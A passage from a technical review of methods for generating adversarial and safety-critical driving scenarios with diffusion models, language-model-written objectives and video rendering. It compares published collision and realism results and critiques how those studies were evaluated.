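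Comparisons within a study are more informative, though each team tested its own method against baselines it set up itself. In all four studies that tested a driver or planner, the team's own diffusion method caused more collisions than STRIVE, by margins ranging from less than one percentage point for AdvDiffuser to 26 points for DiffScene in the right turn. However, the re-implementation of DiffScene caused only half as many collisions as STRIVE on nuScenes. AdvSim, an older search method, caused more collisions than AdvDiffuser, but its traffic was less realistic.

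### Choosing which vehicles to guide

The gradient of the adversarial objective can conflict with the model's learned bias toward ordinary driving, and adding the two gradients then produces a vehicle that is neither a good adversary nor a realistic driver. Some methods adjust the weights of the two gradients. *Causal Composition Diffusion Model for Closed-loop Traffic Generation* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CCDiff, which instead guides only a few vehicles and leaves the rest to the traffic model.

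To choose them, CCDiff builds a graph of which vehicles influence each other. The strength of the link between vehicles $i$ and $j$ is

$$G_{ij}=M_{ij}\,a_{ij},$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, a measure of how much the network uses one vehicle's history when it generates the other's actions. The mask $M_{ij}$ is 1 if the time to collision between the two is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The method then looks for groups of vehicles that are all linked to each other and counts how many such groups each vehicle belongs to. The vehicles with the highest counts receive guidance.

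CCDiff also uses the graph for classifier-free guidance. The network generates actions once with the linked vehicles as input and once with only the vehicle's own history, and the sampler amplifies the difference between the two outputs. This makes each vehicle respond more strongly to the vehicles it is linked to.

The researchers call the graph causal, but attention weights and times to collision do not show that one driver's behaviour causes another's. They acknowledge that this part of the method is hard to evaluate directly and depends on tuned settings. The graph may still be useful for picking vehicles, and their experiments can test whether it is.

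In simulations of 100 nuScenes scenes with five guided vehicles, choosing the vehicles by CCDiff's ranking led to collisions in 46% of scenes, compared with 37% when choosing by distance and 31% when using a human ranking. Vehicles also left the road less often with CCDiff's ranking. The advantage depends on guiding several vehicles. With only one, choosing by distance led to slightly more collisions (32%, compared with 29% for CCDiff's ranking).

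Lin and colleagues also scored CCDiff and older models from 0 to 1 on collisions and realism, the two aims CCDiff is designed to balance. With every vehicle available for guidance, CCDiff scored 0.74 for collisions and 0.76 for realism. CTG, the rule-guided model described earlier, scored 0.56 and 0.77, and STRIVE scored 0.85 and 0.13. Both scores are scaled relative to the methods in the comparison, so they show how the methods rank, not how they perform in absolute terms.

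CCDiff's collision score counts every scene in which any two vehicles collide, and no planner under test takes part. A crash between two background vehicles raises the score, whereas Chang and colleagues count such a crash as a failure of the generator. CCDiff's method of selecting vehicles could be combined with a real planner, but its collision rates do not show how often that planner would fail.

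### Traffic that responds to a dangerous driver

Testers also need other road users to react sensibly when one driver does something dangerous. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Versatile Behavior Diffusion for Generalized Traffic Agent Simulation* that a model that has learned only aggressive driving will struggle to generate the cars that try to avoid the aggressor. Their model, VBD, learns only from normal traffic and generates the movements of up to 64 road users together, so that each trajectory depends on the others.

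VBD was trained on 486,995 nine-second scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The VBD paper rejects nuScenes because that dataset was designed mainly for perception and short-term prediction and lacks a standard way to simulate every road user in closed loop. This criticism applies to most of the work above, since Safe-Sim, AdvDiffuser, guided latent diffusion and CCDiff were all trained on nuScenes.

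In VBD, a predictor proposes 64 trajectories for each road user, with probabilities, and a denoiser turns noise into joint actions for all of them in 50 steps. Either a formula or one of the proposed trajectories can guide the denoiser. As in Safe-Sim, the formula applies to the predicted clean sample. VBD takes five small gradient steps within each denoising step.

VBD drove better in closed loop when Huang and colleagues removed the road users' recent motion from its input and left only their current state. A model given past motion can learn to continue it, which works on recordings but fails in closed loop, where the model has to react to its own earlier actions.

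In the Waymo Sim Agents benchmark, which compares simulated with recorded traffic, the diffusion models VBD and SceneDiffuser scored 0.720 and 0.703 for realism. SMART scored higher, at 0.759. It is an autoregressive model, which generates motion one short piece after another, much as a language model generates text. Huang and colleagues attribute much of the gap between VBD and SMART to how VBD encodes the map. They see VBD's advantage as the ability to control its output through guidance, without retraining.

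They illustrate this control with a car at a stop sign. Without guidance, the car waited and then proceeded. When they guided its final position towards a point further along the road, it ran the stop sign, and a second car gave way without being instructed to. A planner in the second car's place would face a driver who breaks a rule without aiming for a collision, and other traffic that adjusts to the violation. This is closer to what happens on real roads than a car that steers towards the ego vehicle until they collide.

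To create more dangerous scenes, Huang and colleagues guide selected vehicles towards conflicting behaviour or use game-theoretic objectives that give the vehicles different aims. Both methods leave the traffic model unchanged, so a tester can compare a scene with and without the dangerous driver. That comparison would provide the control condition missing from Safe-Sim's table of planners.

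## Asking for a scenario in words and setting how dangerous it is

Guidance lets a tester change the objective without retraining the diffusion model, but someone has to write that objective as differentiable code. A test engineer who wants a car from the right lane to cut in sharply may not know how to write it. Language models can write the code, and some generators also let the user choose how dangerous the scenario should be.

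### Language models as authors of the objective

In *Language-Guided Traffic Simulation via Scene-Level Diffusion*, Zhong, Rempe and colleagues (2023) describe CTG++, a system in which GPT-4 translates a request into a loss function, code whose value is low when the trajectories fit the request. The gradient of this function then guides the denoising. GPT-4 also receives a few helper functions, for example for converting coordinates, and a couple of sample requests with finished code. They chose this approach because there were no traffic recordings paired with descriptions on which to train a diffusion model, much as image generators are trained on captioned images.

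CTG++ also has a better traffic model than its predecessor, CTG. The CTG++ network predicts the motion of all vehicles together. CTG's network predicts each vehicle's motion separately, so a car may not react when the one in front slows down.

The team tested the language interface on two requests in nuScenes scenes: that one vehicle stay 10 to 30 metres from another, and that one vehicle hit another. With the generated code, both CTG and CTG++ met the two requests with an average violation of zero. Under the distance request, 17% of vehicles collided or left the road with CTG++, compared with 34% with CTG. Under the collision request, the figures were 26% and 36%, which presumably include the vehicles meant to collide. Both models used the same loss functions, so the improvement comes from the traffic model, not the language interface. The two requests, both about the distance between two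 vehicles, are a small sample of what testers might ask for.

### One request through LD-Scene

*LD-Scene* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to control an adversarial vehicle. A user might ask for a car to cut in sharply from the right lane. GPT-4o receives this request along with descriptions of the task and the trajectory format, and two ready-made penalties, one for leaving the road and one for collisions between vehicles.

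GPT-4o first assigns the request a level of danger. Words such as "aggressive" or "high-speed" make it strong, words such as "gentle" make it weak, and anything unclear counts as medium. "Sharply" would probably count as strong. GPT-4o then picks the weights in the objective from the range for that level: 0 to 1 for weak, 1 to 10 for medium and 10 to 100 for strong.

GPT-4o then completes a code template. The template already shows how to keep vehicles on the road and prevent unwanted collisions, so only the part specific to the request is missing. For the cut-in, that part might be

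$$J_{\text{adv}}=w_1\min_t d(t)-w_2\max_t|\omega_t|,$$

where $d(t)$ is the distance between the adversarial and ego vehicles, $\omega_t$ is the adversarial vehicle's yaw rate, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights. Lowering $J_{\text{adv}}$ brings the cars together and makes the adversarial vehicle turn quickly. This formula is an invented illustration, but GPT-4o did add a term for turning when Peng and colleagues asked for a collision after a sharp turn.

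A debugger then runs the function in a short closed-loop test. If the code produces an error, GPT-4o receives the code and the error message and returns a corrected version. This repeats until the code runs or it reaches a limit on attempts.

Finally, the function guides a latent diffusion model much like that of Peng, Yao and colleagues, replacing the handwritten collision objective. At each denoising step, the function's gradient adjusts the adversarial vehicle's latent code. LD-Scene generates ten candidates and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

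### What the language model adds

On nuScenes, with a rule-based planner, the adversarial vehicle hit the ego vehicle in 40.8% of LD-Scene's scenarios, far more often than with AdvSim or STRIVE. The handwritten objective of Peng, Yao and colleagues produced collisions in 38.2% of scenarios and took 172 seconds per scenario, compared with 229 seconds for LD-Scene. The two studies give identical figures for AdvSim and STRIVE, so they presumably used the same scenes and planner. The language model therefore hardly strengthens the attack. Its benefit is that the user doesn't have to write the objective, with little loss of quality for a plain request to collide.

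An ablation confirms that the generated function causes the collisions. The chosen vehicle hit the ego vehicle in 1.3% of scenarios without guidance and in 39.7% with the adversarial term alone. Before any attack, the chosen vehicle already hit bystanders in 6.1% of scenarios and left the road in 11.4%. With full guidance, the figures were 4.9% and 12.5%. Most of this implausible behaviour seems to come from the traffic model, and a better-worded request would not remove it.

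The ablation left the language model and the debugger in place, so it cannot show how many functions would have crashed without repair. The debugger should increase the share of code that runs, but because it works from error messages, it cannot directly increase the share that matches the request.

### Weak, medium and strong

Peng and colleagues tested each danger level with one request. The weak request was for a collision at low speed, the medium one for a realistic and physically feasible collision, and the strong one for a vehicle that overtakes the ego vehicle and hits it at high speed. The accelerations below are the adversarial vehicle's, presumably in m/s².

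| Level | Collisions with the ego vehicle | Forward acceleration | Sideways acceleration | Adversarial vehicle off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30.6% | 0.58 | 0.69 | 10.8% |
| Medium | 40.8% | 0.78 | 0.83 | 12.5% |
| Strong | 39.3% | 0.82 | 0.92 | 14.5% |

Forward acceleration rose by 41% and sideways acceleration by 33% from weak to strong, with most of the increase between weak and medium. Although the permitted weights are ten times as large at strong as at medium, the accelerations rose by only 5% and 11% respectively between those two settings, and the collision rate did not rise.

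One possible reason is that the ranges apply to all the weights, including those of the realism penalties. A higher level then strengthens the whole objective relative to the learned traffic model, without necessarily shifting the balance from realism towards danger.

The three requests also describe different manoeuvres, so the table does not isolate the effect of the level. Using the same request at all three levels would test that effect better. Two of the requests specify a speed, but the table covers only acceleration, so readers cannot tell from it whether the "low-speed" collisions were slow. The evidence for Safe-Sim's weight on time to collision is better in this respect, because Chang and colleagues measured how the relative speed changed.

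Peng and colleagues also report that scenarios became more diverse at higher levels. They measured diversity as the largest difference in final position between variants of a scenario, which grew from 60 to 78 metres. In a six-second scenario, greater differences in speed could produce this increase without any new kind of manoeuvre.

"Danger" can mean that a collision is likely or that it is severe. The weak request was for a mild collision, but it also produced fewer collisions. A tester studying low-speed impacts would want milder collisions that are just as frequent.

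### Where the meaning gets lost

The request may be ambiguous. "Sharply" could mean a fast turn, a small gap or a late manoeuvre, and each reading leads to a different function. The illustrative formula above doesn't mention lanes, so a car that swerves into the side of the ego vehicle satisfies it without cutting in. There may also be no car in the right lane. In LD-Scene's main experiments, the adversarial vehicle was the nearest suitable one, so the experiments did not test whether a user could choose where the attack came from. In a short review, *Language-Guided Generation of Specific Driving Scenarios Using Diffusion Models*, Li (2026) warns that ambiguity and language-model hallucinations can produce unintended scenarios even when the system restricts the model to a fixed format.

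Code can also run without errors and measure the wrong thing. Suppose GPT-4 implements a request to stay 10 to 30 metres away by checking only the average distance. A car that spends half the time at 5 metres and half at 35 metres averages 20 metres and gets a perfect score, although it was never within the permitted range. A reversed sign, which would drive the cars apart, causes no error message either. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that CTG++ cannot detect such mistakes automatically. LD-Scene's debugger would probably miss them too, and choosing the best of ten candidates doesn't help if the same faulty function ranks them.

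*Controllable Traffic Simulation through LLM-Guided Hierarchical Reasoning and Refinement* (2024) describes a system with a more informative check. If trajectory generation fails, a second module uses the vehicles' coordinates to refine the function. Coordinates can show that a car never entered the lane, which a Python error message cannot. However, the system first has to detect that the scenario has failed.

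Even a correct function may specify behaviour that the traffic model cannot produce realistically. Peng and colleagues suggest that this limited their strong request, because a vehicle overtaking at high speed in slow traffic can easily miss the moment for a collision. Guidance still returns a scenario then, and the user may not notice that it is a compromise. The rise in off-road driving from 10.8% to 14.5% suggests that some of these compromises are unrealistic. CTG++ has a related limit with complex requests about the map, which its developers propose to address by giving the language model an image of the map.

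### Checking that a scenario matches the request

Most of the evidence that these systems follow requests comes from their developers, who chose both the requests and the measures. LD-Scene's evidence for specific manoeuvres consists of two example scenarios for each of three requests. Li's review, which contains no new experiments, finds that evaluation methods vary too much for direct comparison and calls for shared maps, requests and metrics. Some studies use rule-based validators to check conditions such as speed limits, but Li notes that these can reject unusual but correct behaviour. Independent tests of whether these systems follow requests do not appear to be standard practice in 2026.

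Such a test would not be hard to design. Someone who has not seen the generated code could write a check for each request in advance. To pass the cut-in check, the adversarial vehicle would have to start in the lane to the right, enter the ego vehicle's lane ahead of it and exceed a set sideways acceleration. Applying the same check to scenarios generated from a plain collision request would show how much the wording matters.

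### A danger setting without diffusion

*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE as an alternative to guided diffusion. The user sets the level of danger with a number between 0 and 1. SAGE uses DenseTNT, a motion-prediction network that predicts many possible trajectories for a vehicle, each with a probability, without repeated denoising.

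Preference alignment is the fine-tuning on compared pairs described earlier, except that in SAGE formulas rather than people choose the preferred output. The network proposes 32 trajectories for each scene. Any trajectory that complies with the map beats any that does not. Among the compliant ones, the winner is the one with the better combined score for danger and realism. For a preferred trajectory $\tau^w$ and a rejected one $\tau^l$, the loss is

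$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^w)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^l)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the network in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original network, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how far training moves the network from the original. The loss falls as the preferred trajectory becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. When Nie and colleagues removed the map rule, the network learned to take shortcuts off the road.

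They trained two versions of the network. One weights danger and realism nine to one, and the other one to nine. To set a level $\lambda$, SAGE mixes their parameters:

$$\theta(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{real}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{adv}}.$$

The mixed network generates several candidates, and SAGE picks the one that best fits the user's chosen balance. Averaging the parameters of two arbitrary networks usually gives a useless one, but these two started from the same pretrained network and probably stayed close to it. The mixtures scored about as well as or better than a straight line between the two networks' scores would predict.

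SAGE therefore needs no retraining for a new balance, but its number controls only how aggressive the adversarial vehicle is. SAGE would need another objective and more training to let users request a particular manoeuvre, as LD-Scene does.

Nie and colleagues tested SAGE on about 370 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They recorded the ego vehicle's path in the ordinary scene, generated an attack on that path, and reran the scene with the adversarial vehicle following its fixed trajectory. The ego vehicle either replayed its recorded path or reacted under the control of a reinforcement-learning driver. CAT, an older method in the comparison, picks the most collision-prone trajectory that DenseTNT proposes. The last column gives the penalty for unnatural manoeuvres in the replay test, such as spinning on the spot.

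| Generator | Collisions, replayed ego vehicle | Collisions, reinforcement-learning driver | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, danger 0 | 16.3% | 11.2% | 0.33 |
| SAGE, danger 0.5 | 50.4% | 13.7% | 0.48 |
| SAGE, danger 1 | 76.2% | 28.4% | 1.43 |
| CAT | 94.9% | 30.3% | 8.94 |
| Rule-based | 100% | 65.6% | 2.80 |

The danger setting works, but its effect depends on the driver. Raising the setting from 0 to 0.5 tripled the collision rate for the replayed vehicle but barely changed the rate for the driver that could react, so a tester would have to recalibrate the scale for each system.

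At the highest setting, SAGE caused almost as many collisions as CAT for the reinforcement-learning driver, with a far lower penalty. However, SAGE was trained to reduce this penalty, and on the same scenes used in the test. Its speeds and accelerations were further from the recorded ones than CAT's. Nie and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign of rare but coherent behaviour, though the penalty may also fail to measure something unrealistic.

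SAGE's danger score is higher for earlier collisions because they are harder to avoid, so it may favour crashes that reveal no fault in the planner.

### Whether diffusion is too slow for adversarial training

In adversarial training, the generator keeps producing scenarios that target the driver's current weaknesses as the driver learns. Nie and colleagues argue that diffusion is too slow for this because it requires repeated denoising. Their main experiments don't include a diffusion method, but published generation times allow a rough check of their claim.

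Their driver trains for a million steps, at ten steps per simulated second. With nine-second scenes, that is about 11,000 scenes, of which about 70% would be adversarial under their schedule. Generating these nearly 8,000 scenarios one after another would take about three weeks with LD-Scene, at 229 seconds each, and more than five days with CTG++, at roughly one minute each. More scenes would be needed if some ended early, and running several generators in parallel would shorten the wait. The argument is reasonable for these two systems.

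This argument is weaker for diffusion in general. AdvDiffuser already runs at more than ten updates per second, and one-step generation could reduce the computation further. Scenarios also don't have to be generated during training. Xu and colleagues successfully fine-tuned their driver on DiffScene scenarios generated beforehand.

SAGE seems useful for training. In SAGE's most dangerous scenarios, a driver trained with SAGE collided 31% of the time, compared with 37% for one trained with CAT and 44% for one trained only on ordinary recordings. Scenarios from other generators are a fairer test. On CAT's scenarios, the SAGE-trained driver collided 31% of the time and the CAT-trained driver 30%. On rule-based scenarios, the figures were 33% for the SAGE-trained driver and 29% for a driver trained on such scenarios. The SAGE-trained driver also completed more of its route than any other driver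 in both tests. Some of the benefit may come from the training schedule, which gradually made adversarial scenarios more frequent and more dangerous. None of these drivers trained on diffusion-generated scenarios, so the results don't show which kind of generator trains better drivers.

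## Turning adversarial traffic into camera video

An end-to-end driving model plans from camera images, so a tester cannot directly give it the trajectories that Safe-Sim or LD-Scene produce. To show the model a car cutting in, the tester has to generate realistic video of the manoeuvre from each of the model's cameras. This makes failures harder to interpret, since the model may crash because it handles cut-ins badly or because the car in the video looks wrong.

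The systems described below plan the motion first, without generating images, and render only the result. Ideally, they would render every candidate manoeuvre and keep those that make the driving model fail on the video, but this takes too much compute. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, report that a six-camera clip of 5.4 seconds takes about 1.4 GPU-hours to render. Finding 50 scenes by rendering every candidate would take roughly 4,300 GPU-hours.

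### How Challenger works

Xu, Li and colleagues, in *Challenger*, turn a background vehicle in a recorded nuScenes scene into an adversarial vehicle and generate the matching video. (They are a different team from DiffScene's.) The paper first appeared in 2025, and a revised version followed at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The method has eight steps:

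1. Challenger loads the scene as a map and a set of three-dimensional boxes, one for each object. It picks a background vehicle at random and leaves all the others on their recorded paths.
2. A diffusion model proposes a batch of paths for the chosen vehicle. The model is unconditional, so it has learned from nuPlan how cars move but receives neither the map nor the surrounding traffic.
3. A controller steers a simulated vehicle along each path. The simulation uses a bicycle model, a simple set of equations of motion, adjusted to the chosen vehicle. This removes movements that the vehicle could not perform.
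4. A score rewards paths that come close to the ego vehicle. It penalises leaving the road and touching anything, including the ego vehicle.
5. Challenger draws a new batch from the old one, with replacement, so the best paths appear several times and most poor ones drop out. It adds some noise to each copy, denoises it and returns to step 3.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, the vehicle follows the best path until the next planning moment, when the search starts again.
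7. Challenger discards the scene if the adversarial vehicle touches anything, or if the ego vehicle could no longer follow its recorded path safely.
8. MagicDriveDiT, a video diffusion model trained on nuScenes, turns the map and boxes into video from six cameras.

Step 5 combines selection with partial diffusion. Neither needs a gradient, so the score can include yes-or-no checks such as whether two boxes overlap. In a test on 20 scenes, the end-to-end driving model UniAD failed on 6.2% of samples with the full method, 3.5% without the repeated rounds, and 0.8% with neither the rounds nor the score.

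A scene takes about 14 minutes on a server with four graphics processors. Rendering takes nearly half of that time, and sampling paths from the diffusion model takes only 2%.

The search does not use the driving model under test. Xu and colleagues considered scoring each path by the model's failures but rejected this because it would take too much computation. Challenger's vehicles are therefore adversarial in a limited sense, because they pass close to the path a human once drove, whatever the model under test would do.

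### Four driving models on Challenger's scenes

Xu and colleagues generated 156 adversarial scenes with 6,115 samples. In each sample, the driving model plans the next three seconds, and a collision means the planned path hits an object. They also recreated the ordinary nuScenes validation scenes with the same renderer. The table gives collision rates averaged over planning horizons of one, two and three seconds.

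| Driving model | Original recordings | Ordinary scenes, re-rendered | Adversarial scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% |

The adversarial scenes had about 7 to 19 times as many collisions as the re-rendered scenes, which are the proper control for a test on generated video. Xu and colleagues report larger increases, of 8.6 to 26.1 times, because they compare the adversarial scenes with the original recordings and so include the effect of rendering.

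Re-rendering raised the collision rates by at most 0.11 percentage points, which is small in absolute terms. The relative increases ranged from 10% to 65%, but they are based on few collisions. At the three-second horizon, for example, DiffusionDrive went from about 10 colliding samples to 24, out of roughly 6,000.

A model may collide more often in adversarial traffic because it has less room for error, even if it doesn't react badly to aggressive driving. If an adversarial vehicle passes within a metre, a planner that is usually half a metre off would hit it more often than a vehicle that passes farther away, even if it responded equally well to both.

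To test whether failures transfer between models, Xu and colleagues took the scenes in which one model collided at least once and ran the other three models on them. The other models also failed in 45% to 85% of these scenes, depending on the pair. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of shared weaknesses, but the rates need to be compared with how often each model fails across all 156 scenes. VAD's plans collided within three seconds in 9% of samples, an average of between three and four samples per scene, so VAD might fail in most scenes regardless of which model was used to select them.

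### Near misses in SafeMVDrive

*SafeMVDrive* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) chooses the adversarial vehicle from the camera images. Maps and boxes can omit a barrier between two vehicles, so a rule that picks the nearest vehicle may pick one that cannot reach the ego vehicle. The paper uses a vision-language model fine-tuned for the task, and 75% of the vehicles it chose could cause a collision, compared with 53% for the nearest-vehicle rule. An older rule based on distance and speed reached 76% but found fewer of the suitable vehicles. The correct answers came from a traffic simulator that does not use camera images, so they may not account for some of the same barriers.

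SafeMVDrive then generates the motion in two stages. First, gradient guidance steers the adversarial vehicle into the ego vehicle. Next, the simulation restarts, the adversarial vehicle repeats its motion, and guidance steers the ego vehicle out of the way. UniMLVG, a video diffusion model, renders the near miss.

The second stage is needed because video generators are trained on almost no collisions and render them badly. Zhou and colleagues measured this by showing people pairs of videos and asking which looked more realistic. The realism score is the share of comparisons a video won, with undecided answers counting as half a win.

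| Motion in the video | UniAD's plan collides within 3 seconds | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.7% | 0.60 |
| Collision | 22.8% | 0.33 |
| Near miss | 30.3% | 0.57 |

UniMLVG rendered all three sets, so the first row, with ordinary scenes, is again the control. UniAD rarely failed on those scenes, so the use of generated video alone is unlikely to cause the failures.

However, the realism scores also show a gap in this control. The same generator produced convincing ordinary traffic but unconvincing collisions, so rendering quality depends on the manoeuvre. Challenger avoids collisions too, but its vehicles come unusually close to the ego vehicle and may appear at angles that are rare in nuScenes. A renderer can therefore pass the test on ordinary scenes and still distort the adversarial vehicle during the manoeuvre being tested.

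In the near-miss videos, the ego vehicle is already braking or swerving, so UniAD has to plan from the middle of that manoeuvre. Zhou and colleagues name the changes in the ego vehicle's speed as one reason for the failures. Rendering the same ego motion without the adversarial vehicle would show how much of the 30% is due to that motion.

### Manoeuvre or rendering

Collision rates on ordinary scenes are a coarse check, because a planner can respond quite differently to generated video without hitting anything. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Drive&Gen*, a study by Waymo and its research partners, compared the planned paths directly. They generated video with the same layout as a recorded scene and drew ten plans from one planner for each version. With $\tau_i$ for the plans on real video and $\tau'_j$ for those on generated video, the distance between the two sets is

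$$D=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\min_j\lVert\tau_i-\tau'_j\rVert+\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\min_i\lVert\tau_i-\tau'_j\rVert.$$

Wang and colleagues matched each plan with the nearest plan in the other set. To test whether $D$ was larger than chance would explain, they shuffled the 20 plans into two random groups 1,000 times and recalculated $D$ each time. They counted the planner's response as different if fewer than 5% of the shuffled distances exceeded the original.

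The test found no significant difference in 69.6% of 5,000 scenes. For perfect video, that figure would be about 95%, since the test gives a false alarm in 5% of cases. The test also misses many real differences. When the researchers withheld the positions of the other vehicles from the generator, so that cars appeared in the wrong places, the test still found no significant difference in 55.3% of scenes.

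The planner's average error over five seconds rose from 0.75 (presumably metres) on real video to 0.86 on generated video. Changing the generated scene to rain or midnight raised it only to between 0.87 and 0.88. Generated video therefore disturbed this planner more than rain or darkness did. The videos had only 128 by 128 pixels, so a sharper generator might raise the error less.

A more direct way to check a crash is to see whether the driving model detected the adversarial vehicle beforehand. Seyam and colleagues did this on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark that puts a stationary, oncoming or crossing vehicle in the ego vehicle's way. In 95.9% of DiffusionDrive's collisions and 95.8% of SparseDrive's, the model had detected the threat in at least half of the relevant observations, so most of these crashes can't be due to an unrecognisable car.

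NeuroNCAP renders its images from three-dimensional reconstructions of real streets, so the result may not hold for diffusion video. The model may also detect a car that flickers from frame to frame but misjudge its speed. Even so, repeating this check on Challenger's videos would separate the crashes in which the model failed to detect the car from those in which it detected the car but planned badly.

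### Attacks aimed at one planner

Seyam and colleagues also found a way to involve the planner in the search without rendering. They copied the planning head, the part of the driving model that turns internal features into a path, and kept its parameters fixed. In place of the camera input, they trained a small adapter $A_\theta$ that computes similar features from a list $b$ of vehicles, lanes and the ego vehicle's state:

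$$\hat\pi(b)=f_{\text{head}}\big(A_\theta(b)\big).$$

The resulting substitute $\hat\pi$ is differentiable, so gradients can adjust the acceleration and steering of an adversarial vehicle. The search keeps attacks that differ in timing and angle of approach, then selects the one that comes closest to the ego vehicle. A separate solver looks for an escape route and rejects the scene if none exists, which happened for 15% of attacks. Only the last step uses diffusion, when MagicDriveV2 (the later name of Challenger's renderer) renders the video.

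On recorded scenes, about 60% to 67% of the collisions the substitute predicted also occurred with the real planner, and it missed nearly half of the real planner's collisions. Of the 50 attacks rendered for each planner, SparseDrive hit the adversarial vehicle in 32 and DiffusionDrive in 26.

The team then fine-tuned both planners on these scenes, using the escape route as the correct answer. They compared the results with those from three other sets of 50 scenes from the same renderer. The table gives collision rates on NeuroNCAP.

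| Scenes used for fine-tuning | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| The ego vehicle recovers from its own errors | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Challenger's method | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks aimed at the planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Training on the attacks halved collisions even in images from a different kind of renderer. This is the best available evidence that the manoeuvres matter and that the attacks did not exploit only quirks of MagicDriveV2. The perception part of both planners stayed fixed during training, so the planners did not simply learn to recognise generated cars. Training on MagicDriveV2 recovery scenes without an adversarial vehicle helped much less.

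Some of the improvement comes from giving the planner better paths to learn from, rather than from better attacks. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell to 30.8% when the scripted scenes used the solver's escape routes, compared with 34.3% when they did not. Challenger is at a particular disadvantage because its training target is the recorded path, which does not respond to the adversarial vehicle. Its developers do not intend the videos for training deployed systems.

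The weaknesses were also partly specific to each planner. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell only to 30.8% when it trained on attacks aimed at SparseDrive, compared with 19.2% when it trained on attacks aimed at itself. A tester who reuses adversarial videos for a new driving model will probably miss many of its weaknesses.

These experiments suggest that the manoeuvre is the more likely cause of most failures on adversarial video, but they do not establish the cause of any particular crash. Before reporting a crash as a fault in the driving model, a tester should at least check that the model detected the adversarial vehicle in the right place.

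### Making six cameras agree

A car that cuts in from the side passes from one camera's view to another's. The generated video must show it with the same shape, size and colour in both views, at positions consistent with a single object in space. Otherwise, a driving model that combines the images could detect two cars, or one that jumps from place to place.

Video diffusion models learn this agreement from data. According to *Risk-Controllable Multi-View Diffusion for Driving Scenario Generation* (2026), the original MagicDrive is conditioned on the camera positions, the map and the boxes, and its network compares the views as it generates them. The same paper describes multi-view geometry as still fragile in moving outdoor scenes. Errors can also build up in long videos. UniMLVG, for example, generates a nine-second scene 19 frames at a time and starts each piece from the last frame of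 the previous one, which can carry errors forward.

Reconstruction avoids much of this problem because every camera view comes from one three-dimensional model. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) represents nuScenes streets as clouds of soft coloured blobs, a technique called Gaussian splatting, and moves a recorded car onto a collision course. A classical path search plans the motion, and a diffusion model only repairs the images afterwards, for instance where the car shows a side that the cameras never recorded properly.

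They also tested whether driving models could detect the moved car. At 5 to 15 metres, SparseDrive detected it in 99.5% of unobstructed views and UniAD in 98%. At 25 to 35 metres, the rates were 72% and 65%. This decline may have little to do with rendering, since distant cars occupy few pixels, but confirming that would require detection rates for real cars at the same distances. The automatic checks missed some faults, which the team removed by eye.

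### What open-loop video leaves out

Challenger and SafeMVDrive both produce finished videos, which allow only open-loop tests. The video plays out the same way whether the driving system reacts early or late.

Challenger's filter makes this worse because it guarantees that the recorded path is safe. A planner that reproduced this path without using the camera images would get a perfect score. As with any replayed traffic, a cautious planner that slowed down could register a false collision.

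Seyam and colleagues ran into this problem when they fine-tuned DiffusionDrive on scenes made with Challenger's method. The training reduced the planner's collision rate on Challenger's own test from 1.67% to 0.63%, the best result on that test, but brought no improvement in closed loop on NeuroNCAP. Fine-tuning on attacks aimed at the planner halved its closed-loop collisions but reduced its collision rate on Challenger's test only to 1.02%.

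CriticalScenes provides a second example. Fine-tuning reduced the distance between UniAD's plans and the reference path on held-out dangerous scenes from 16.8 to 2.0 metres after three seconds, but its collision rate on NeuroNCAP only fell from 66.7% to 65.2%. Before fine-tuning, the error was already 7.2 metres after one second, a difference that would require a car to brake or swerve at about 14 m/s². Something in the generated data probably disrupted UniAD's planning, and much of the training may have gone into correcting that.

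SparseDrive improved far more, from 52.7% to 28.2%. However, Theocharous and colleagues chose the training stage with the best closed-loop performance, which makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it would on a fresh test. On the same benchmark, Seyam and colleagues measured only 28.0% for SparseDrive before any fine-tuning. This is presumably because the test set-ups differed, so the two methods can't be compared by their final rates.

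Closed-loop tests with cameras are easier in a conventional simulator. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses CARLA, whose graphics engine draws whatever the vehicles do next. The paper's diffusion model takes an image from the adversarial vehicle's front camera and outputs that vehicle's future motion and its throttle, steering and brake commands. It does not generate images. Collision guidance switches on only when the adversarial vehicle is already near its target, so it otherwise drives normally.

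With this guidance, collisions with PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner, rose from 5.7 to 20.8 per kilometre on ten test routes. They also rose for UniAD and VAD, which drive from camera images. CARLA rendered the scenes the same way with and without guidance, so rendering cannot explain the increase. The drawback is that CARLA's images look less like real recordings. The diffusion model also takes almost a second to make each decision, but the simulator can be paused until it finishes.

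### Simulators built by driving companies

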